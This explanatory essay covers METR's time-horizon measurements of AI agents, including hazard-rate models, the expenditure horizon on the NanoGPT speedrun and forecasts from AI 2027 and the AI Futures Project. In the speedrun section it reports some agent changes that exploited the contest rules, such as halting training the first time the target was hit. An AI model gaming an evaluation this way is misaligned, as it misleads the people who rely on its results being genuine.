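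Results from 2026 provide a better test, because forecasters wrote down what the old trend implied before seeing them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra noted that the best horizon at the start of the year was about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of it. By November, the best horizon had reached about 40 hours. A doubling every 3.6 months would turn five hours into about 50 over a full year, which is much closer to the result. The comparison is imperfect because the five-hour figure came from TH1.1 and the 40-hour figure from TH2, which uses estimated human times. But those estimates would have to be at least twice the true times for the result to fit the old trend.

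The doubts concern the small number of tasks and models behind each estimate. The TH1.1 release covered 14 models, and METR gave no confidence interval for the trend since 2024. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that only 14 of the original tasks were in the range of lengths that determined the best models' horizons at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI had said it was specifically training its coding models to do. shash42 argues that the chart measures exactly the skills companies are working on, but does not accuse them of training to look good on it. If so, the speed-up is real for those skills and may not extend to others.

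A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replied that many different curves fit the relation between success and task length, and that all of them produce the same exponential trend. This answers doubts about which curve to use, but no choice of curve can make up for having too few tasks.

It is much less certain that growth sped up again during 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but Lee concluded that this could be a statistical artefact because the interval is so wide. TH2's longer tasks reduce the problem of models reaching the top of the suite, but its doubling time of 3.6 months is still longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) that TH1.1 showed for models released from 2024 to the end of 2025.

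The data also fit several growth curves. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that four reasonable curves fit the TH1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. For models released up to March 2025, however, METR found that an exponential curve fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also provides evidence of a recent speed-up. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it does not depend on a few long software tasks. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and used a similar index to compare the company's models, including some it had not released. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), they concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice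 as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the difference to AI systems that help with the research.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same growth rate before and after. Only the results from unreleased models rule this out, and outsiders cannot check them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published version because it could help competitors.

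The index also tracks only one company, Anthropic, and Naam notes that much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. They leave open how much AI itself contributed.

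## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks, and does difficulty stop rising at some length?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the length of task the agent can manage:

number of steps = ln s / ln p

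| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When an agent's accuracy is already high, small improvements let it do much longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a point on a test of single steps, but the agent makes half as many mistakes and can do tasks twice as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. In this simple model, the error rate only has to halve every seven months for the time horizon to double every seven months.

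The formula assumes that a mistake is equally likely at every step and that the agent never corrects one. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues designed a long but very easy task. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by carrying out the instructions badly.

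All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. The models became less accurate as the task went on, which contradicts the formula's first assumption.

This could have happened because the text the model had to read kept getting longer, or because it contained more and more of the model's own errors. To separate these causes, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When they removed every error, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the largest ones hardly declined. When they added errors, accuracy fell further, even in larger models. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Language models learn to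 continue a text in the most likely way, which may mean following a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, however, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single answer. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. When models reasoned and the required success rate was 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. By the formula above, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one mistake in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 10,000.

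Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one in which an agent shops on a simulated website. But leading agents now reason before they act, so the effect probably explains fewer of their failures than it did for older models. The running-sum task also leaves out an important part of writing software, where an agent can run its program, see the error and fix it.

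### A constant chance of failure

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps of equal size, but they do have human times. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed treating each minute of human time as a step. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, however far it has already got. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next unit, given success so far, the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, the success rate depends only on the task's human time t and the agent's 50% horizon h:

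success probability = 0.5^(t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about one third. The 90% horizon should be about one seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. The 99% horizon would need about six doublings to reach the current 50% horizon. That would take three and a half to four years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and less than two years at one every 3.6 months.

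In early 2025 the evidence fitted Ord's curve reasonably well. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about one quarter, while Ord's curve predicts about one third. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. He found that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two.

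Claude Opus 4.6 fits much less well. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, so the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's curve gives 70 minutes. The two curves also disagree about longer tasks:

| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
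| 40 hours | 10% | 33% |

Opus 4.6 does worse than the constant-hazard model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. The ten-to-one ratio probably exaggerates this pattern. When METR excluded the model's few failures on very short tasks, the ratio fell to about four to one, the same ratio reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Even that ratio implies a flatter curve than a constant hazard would produce.

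### What a flat curve can mean

One explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. An agent may be most likely to fail early on, when it has to understand the problem and choose an approach, and less likely to fail later if the approach is sound.

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to fall if we look only at the average success rate over both kinds. That average drops to 80% at about 80 minutes and to 50% at six and a half hours, a ratio of nearly five to one. At 40 hours the agent still succeeds a quarter of the time, because it completes half of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

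Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but he came to favour a falling hazard after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve adds a number k to the constant-hazard model. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the idea that agents have a half-life.

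Estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6 and have hardly changed over the years. Horizons grew because newer models fail less often at every point in a task. METR's human testers had a k of about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the agent would therefore do better on very short tasks and the person on very long ones. The lower human k might mean that people recover better from their mistakes, or only that the testers differed in ability, which flattens the human curve just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks does.

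For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means a shorter horizon at high reliability. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant hazard. This figure is very uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, and Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant or rising hazard can produce exactly the same curve, so more data of this kind would not settle the question.

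Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a two-hour task as once at an otherwise identical four-hour task, since both require four hours' worth of work without a failure. The length at which the agent succeeds twice in a row half the time should therefore be exactly half of its ordinary 50% horizon. That length should be less than half of the ordinary horizon if the hazard falls during a task, and more than half if it rises. This is true however much the tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

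Zhao applied this test to METR's public records, which contain tens of thousands of attempts. The two-success horizon of the strongest models was typically 70% to 75% of their ordinary horizon, which points to a rising hazard. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the TH1 data, the result was statistically significant even when Zhao compared only attempts that METR started at different times. That comparison removes the effect of technical faults confined to a single batch of attempts, but not of faults shared by several batches.

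The results from TH1.1 are weaker. In the main analysis, nine of the ten strongest models showed a significantly rising hazard, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that half of a four-hour task is like a two-hour task. If it isn't, the result may mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than their human times increase. To find out, somebody would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

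Hamilton's result is therefore poor evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Differences between tasks seem to explain the flat curve better. The 33% success rate that METR's curve predicts for Opus 4.6 on 40-hour tasks might then mean that the model completes about a third of them nearly every time and fails the rest nearly every time. An employer could get a lot of useful work from such an agent, but only after finding out which tasks it can do.

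### The argument that difficulty levels off

Some forecasters think that beyond a certain length, tasks stop getting much harder. Someone who can run a month-long project already knows how to plan, keep notes, notice that an approach is failing and try another. Running a year-long project takes mostly the same skills, used for longer. On METR's chart, going from a working month to a working year is about 3.6 doublings, the same as from one hour to 12. If the later doublings require fewer new skills, developers should get through them faster, and time horizons would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

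In a more abstract version of the argument, an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so growth must speed up before such an AI can exist. Thomas Kwa, in the January 2026 note for METR, called this a good argument but added that there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

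An agent doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. Although the simple formula gives an infinite number of steps only if p is exactly 1, an agent that finds and repairs its mistakes as fast as it makes them never accumulates enough to ruin the task. Software engineers do this with tests, reviews and backups, which is how people who make mistakes every day can finish projects that last for years.

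People don't have an infinite horizon on METR's scale either, which weakens the argument from the end point. METR's testers often failed the longest tasks, so an AI that exactly matched skilled individuals would fail some of them too. The argument works only for an AI that matches what people can achieve with enough time, colleagues and second attempts. It also doesn't establish the task length at which the speed-up should begin.

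Nguyen and Fithian found a plateau in difficulty for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, which suggests that difficulty can level off for a while. But difficulty rose again after 30 minutes, and a plateau between a month and a year could end the same way.

### What long projects add

The argument against levelling off is that long projects require new skills. Lee notes that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that goals can change along the way. These complications are much more likely to arise over a year than in an afternoon. For example, a team that spends a year on a new payment system may discover partway through that the law has changed, and later that customers want something else.

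People also learn during a long project. The lidar designer in Steven Byrnes's objection to Ngo spends the month developing concepts that exist nowhere else, and could develop many more in a year. An agent would also have to learn such concepts, and either remember them or repeatedly work them out again from its notes.

METR's rule against counting easily divided work as one long task strengthens this objection. In a year-long task by METR's definition, the work in December depends on what somebody learned in February. The levelling-off argument is most convincing for year-long projects that resemble twelve separate months of work, but the rule tends to exclude those projects.

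Researchers can more easily measure how much people and agents gain from extra time. METR (2026) notes that agents did better than people on small budgets of time or money, but people overtook them on larger budgets. This happened in two earlier benchmarks: PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research, and METR's own RE-Bench.

Even if an agent can improve a program more than a person can for $1,000, running it again may not double the improvement. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples faster than a person would, but finds few left on a second run. A person with a ladder works more slowly but can keep going. If this is right, an agent's advantage depends on how much work agents have already done on the problem, not on how much people have done.

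### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR turned this comparison into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure uses the size of the improvement instead of a pass or fail, and it counts the cost of experiments as well as of running the model.

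METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes.

To estimate how much human labor progress takes, METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors. They said six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code. Together, these sources suggested about 16 hours for each 1% of speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost of each 1% seems to have stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contributors said good ideas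 were getting harder to find, but their tools and intuitions had improved.

METR then had six models work alone on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 and five days per run. It later re-tested every improvement they reported, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had no confirmed improvements, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a speed-up of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300 with about 1.5%. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's work, while METR estimates that people have put about 1,650 hours into the whole speedrun.

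The agents mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, many of them small variations on the same few ideas. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but thought about 70% of the best two models' changes were good enough to accept, and praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading the training data, which it had found by studying what took the most time. Some of the rejected changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping the training the first time the model hit the target.

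GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off early. The newer models kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars, but each further gain of the same size required about twice as much total spending as the last, whereas each 1% gain cost people roughly the same. METR thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, but it doubts that a cheaper set-up would have led to much larger speed-ups.

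The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% speed-up for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The ranking of the models changes much less, so the measure is better for comparing agents than for estimating how many dollars' worth of research one can do. The starting point also already included some AI-written improvements, which left fewer easy gains.

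The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were already out when the article appeared. Since the expenditure horizon rose from nothing to thousands of dollars between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, newer models may well do much better. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually stop shrinking faster than people's. The two curves would then never cross, and the agent would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. The lack of an expenditure horizon would also be a more practical sign that difficulty has levelled off than an infinite time horizon, because researchers could observe it without building year-long tasks.

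For now, money seems to be a minor obstacle on tasks that agents can do. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. About 30 attempts would therefore cost as much as one person's work. But agents tend to fail the same tasks every time, and the speedrun shows that they also tend to return to the same ideas, so 30 attempts don't make success almost certain, as they would if they were independent.

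### What would a horizon of several years mean?

Kwa warned in METR's note against speculating about the effects of horizons of months or years. Nobody has defined the full range of long tasks that a test should sample, so two reasonable research teams could build different suites and find different growth rates. All of METR's tasks at the time were also self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon on self-contained tasks might therefore be unable to handle an ordinary three-year project. Kwa was also unsure how much feedback from a manager to assume when defining such a horizon.

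Doubling an AI's time horizon does not necessarily double the amount of work it can automate. Kwa expects an agent with a longer horizon to need human help less often, but to fail in more complicated ways. If it needs help half as often but each problem takes a person twice as long to fix, the person spends as much time helping as before.

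## How do forecasters turn time horizons into dates?

To predict a date from time horizons, a forecaster has to choose a starting horizon, a growth curve, and the horizon at which AI would reach a milestone such as automating AI research. METR's measurements give the starting horizon to within a factor of two at best. They are less reliable for choosing the growth curve, and they don't show how long a horizon the milestone requires.

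### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the best 50% horizon in April 2026 was 17.4 hours, close to Claude Mythos Preview's roughly 16 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 9.6 times as long, or 3.3 doublings away. At the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach a one-month horizon in about 12 months, in April 2027. At the original rate of seven months per doubling, they would need about 23 months, until March 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.8 doublings away, which would take 25 months at the faster rate and 48 at the slower one.

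Starting instead from METR's November 2026 result of about 40 hours delays the two faster dates by at most three months. Other choices matter more. If the milestone requires an 80% success rate, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, agents need two more doublings, which add 7 to 14 months. One might also expect the slower rate if recent progress came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning that, as Ord argues, will soon become too expensive to continue.

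The calculation changes completely if growth is superexponential, as it might be if very long tasks are not much harder than long ones. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take:

time = T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for all further doublings never exceeds 10 × T, or ten times the length of the first. The table gives the number of months after April 2026 in each case.

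| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from 17.4 hours | Steady, 3.6 months each | Steady, 7 months each | Shrinking, from 3.6 months | Shrinking, from 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 3.3 | 12 | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 working year | 6.8 | 25 | 48 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 working years | 10.2 | 37 | 71 | 24 | 46 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | never | 36 | 70 |

Whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks hardly matters for reaching a one-month horizon, but it changes the date for a ten-year horizon by one to two years. The choice of required horizon also matters less if doubling times shrink. Going from one working year to ten takes another 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but about five months if each doubling is faster than the last.

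### The model behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind belongs to AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the scenario's crucial first step, the superhuman coder, might arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for every human research engineer using 5% of its computing power.

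Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and faster recent ones. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

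Forecasters disagreed widely about the required horizon. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on the real work of an AI company, if the best engineers, with strong incentives, set the human times. Because benchmark tasks differ from real work and METR times people differently, Lifland estimated that this corresponded to ten years on an extended version of METR's suite, which is 20 times as long. The ten-year figure was very uncertain, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

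The formulas above show how much these choices matter. The table starts from March 2025 and leaves out every other part of the model.

| Forecaster | Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 10.0 | late 2028 | mid-2027 |
| Lifland | 10 years | 16.3 | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

The full model adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released. It also assumes that AI speeds up research along the way, which is largely why Lifland's median, August 2027, was earlier than either date in the table for a ten-year horizon. In May 2025, Lifland changed the model to better account for diminishing returns to research, which alone moved the median 13 months later. With other changes, the median became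 February 2029.

Lifland trusted another method more. It starts with the date when agents would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, and adds time for each ability they still lack. Assuming progress continued at the 2024 rate, Lifland allowed 18 months for agents to reach month-long tasks, three months for large codebases, six for working from vague goals without ready-made tests, and about seven for becoming fast and cheap. With some smaller items, Lifland's medians add up to about three and a half years. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18 months for vague goals alone, and their medians add up to more than six years. This method makes the gap between benchmarks and real work easier to see, but it still depends mostly on judgement.

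### An objection to the growth curve

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the shrinking doublings. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, pointed out that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. An AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if that required a horizon of a trillion years. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

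The original model also treated the 10% reduction as certain, although the date depends heavily on it. With a reduction of 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, in 2032 instead of late 2028.

Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for expecting a curve of this kind: horizons had grown faster since 2024, and going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for any particular curve, since it could be a single change to a faster steady rate. titotal also doubted that later doublings would be easier for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might complete a week-long programming task by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience.

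Replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and dropped one argument for superexponential growth. But they still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, with a probability of roughly 25% to 40% in their revised models. Lifland argued that the case for shrinking doubling times is much stronger at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems far easier than going from one day to ten. The May 2025 revision had therefore made shrinking less likely at first and more likely as the horizon grows, and had treated the size of the reduction as uncertain.

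titotal's mathematical point seems decisive against the original curve. When doublings shrink this quickly from the start, the length of the measured horizon barely affects the date, and METR's data matter mainly through the doubling time. Lifland's reply is a reason to expect faster growth eventually, but not from a horizon of 15 minutes.

### Later models and other yardsticks

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025 and predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than that forecast had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would help less before coding was fully automated. The new milestone was the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028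 by April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The model still used a required time horizon as the threshold for an automated coder. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and the predicted date depends heavily on how superexponential the growth in time horizons is.

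On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra suggested that a fairly short horizon could be enough for some projects. She observed that most year-long projects resemble several tasks of a few weeks each, which different people can do at the same time. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a large project by dividing it among the others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than people do. An 80-hour horizon is only 2.2 doublings above 17.4 hours, though doing such tasks consistently requires a much higher success rate than 50%. Lifland's ten-year requirement in 2025 was 250 times as long as 80 hours.

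To depend less on such guesses, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simple version, the extra speed (the uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, from August 2026 to about May 2028.

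Forecasters can more easily say what uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon it would have, but uplift is harder to measure. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.2 would put the automated coder in 2029, and an uplift of 4 in September 2027.

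The other method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. This method avoids artificial tasks, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

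### How have the forecasts fared?

The AI 2027 model's horizon curve has held up well so far. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.5 months from March 2025, it would have reached about 80 minutes in February 2026 and just under two hours in April. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, it would have reached about 95 minutes in February and two hours 20 minutes in April. The best measured 80% horizon was 70 minutes in February (Claude Opus 4.6), slightly below both curves, and four hours in April (Claude Mythos Preview), above both. However, the task suite had changed, and 80% horizons are especially uncertain.

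Progress was somewhat slower than the wider AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, their team put it at 70% to 90%. But the newsletter Second Thoughts noted that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI was giving researchers only 17% of the uplift predicted for that point. Revenue reached 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it. In early 2026, then, the model had predicted horizons much more accurately than their effect on research.

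Other forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the task suite METR was using. Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and later called this estimate seriously wrong.

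Cotra's forecast is the clearest test because it named a number and a date. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Of the 19 software tasks rated at more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded that her forecast had been much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

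METR's November figure of about 40 hours suggests that Cotra's first forecast was too low and the second too high. At 3.6 months per doubling, the figure would be less than 50 hours by the end of December, about twice the first forecast and half the second. The comparison isn't final, because METR's figure covers only publicly available models and newer ones may do better. Still, Cotra, an experienced forecaster who works at METR, changed a ten-month prediction by a factor of four after one new model, which suggests that forecasts of dates several years away aren't precise to within months.

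### What if AI speeds up AI research?

A horizon curve can also bend upwards because AI helps build its successors. If AI made progress twice as fast, a doubling that used to take seven months would take three and a half. Better models would then arrive sooner and help even more. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Lifland's revised model from May 2025 assumes that each doubling of the total research effort so far yields the same amount of progress. AI therefore has to add effort quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

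The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and training, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. They found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

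METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and alone makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. According to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that these could not explain why it had lasted.

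The timing also fits, since progress sped up in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. Rodriguez adds that the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising.

Staff reports of their own productivity are less useful. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, up from half that a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and an employee who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

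Toby Ord disputes the size of the speed-up. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI still caused 80% of the increase, it would be making progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the top of Greenblatt's original range.

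The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main evidence overall. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may be true, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the point in dispute. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

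METR itself gave two reasons why the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index can also understate progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, although AI systems have begun to solve some of the most famous open mathematics problems.

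A change in training methods can also change the trend's growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models probably do not fully explain METR's result, because METR's comparison period already includes the first year of these models.

Horizon forecasts may also count the same speed-up twice. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from recent models, and AI may already have helped build some of them. A forecaster who starts from 3.6 months should therefore add only the acceleration still to come, not divide the whole doubling time by 1.9.

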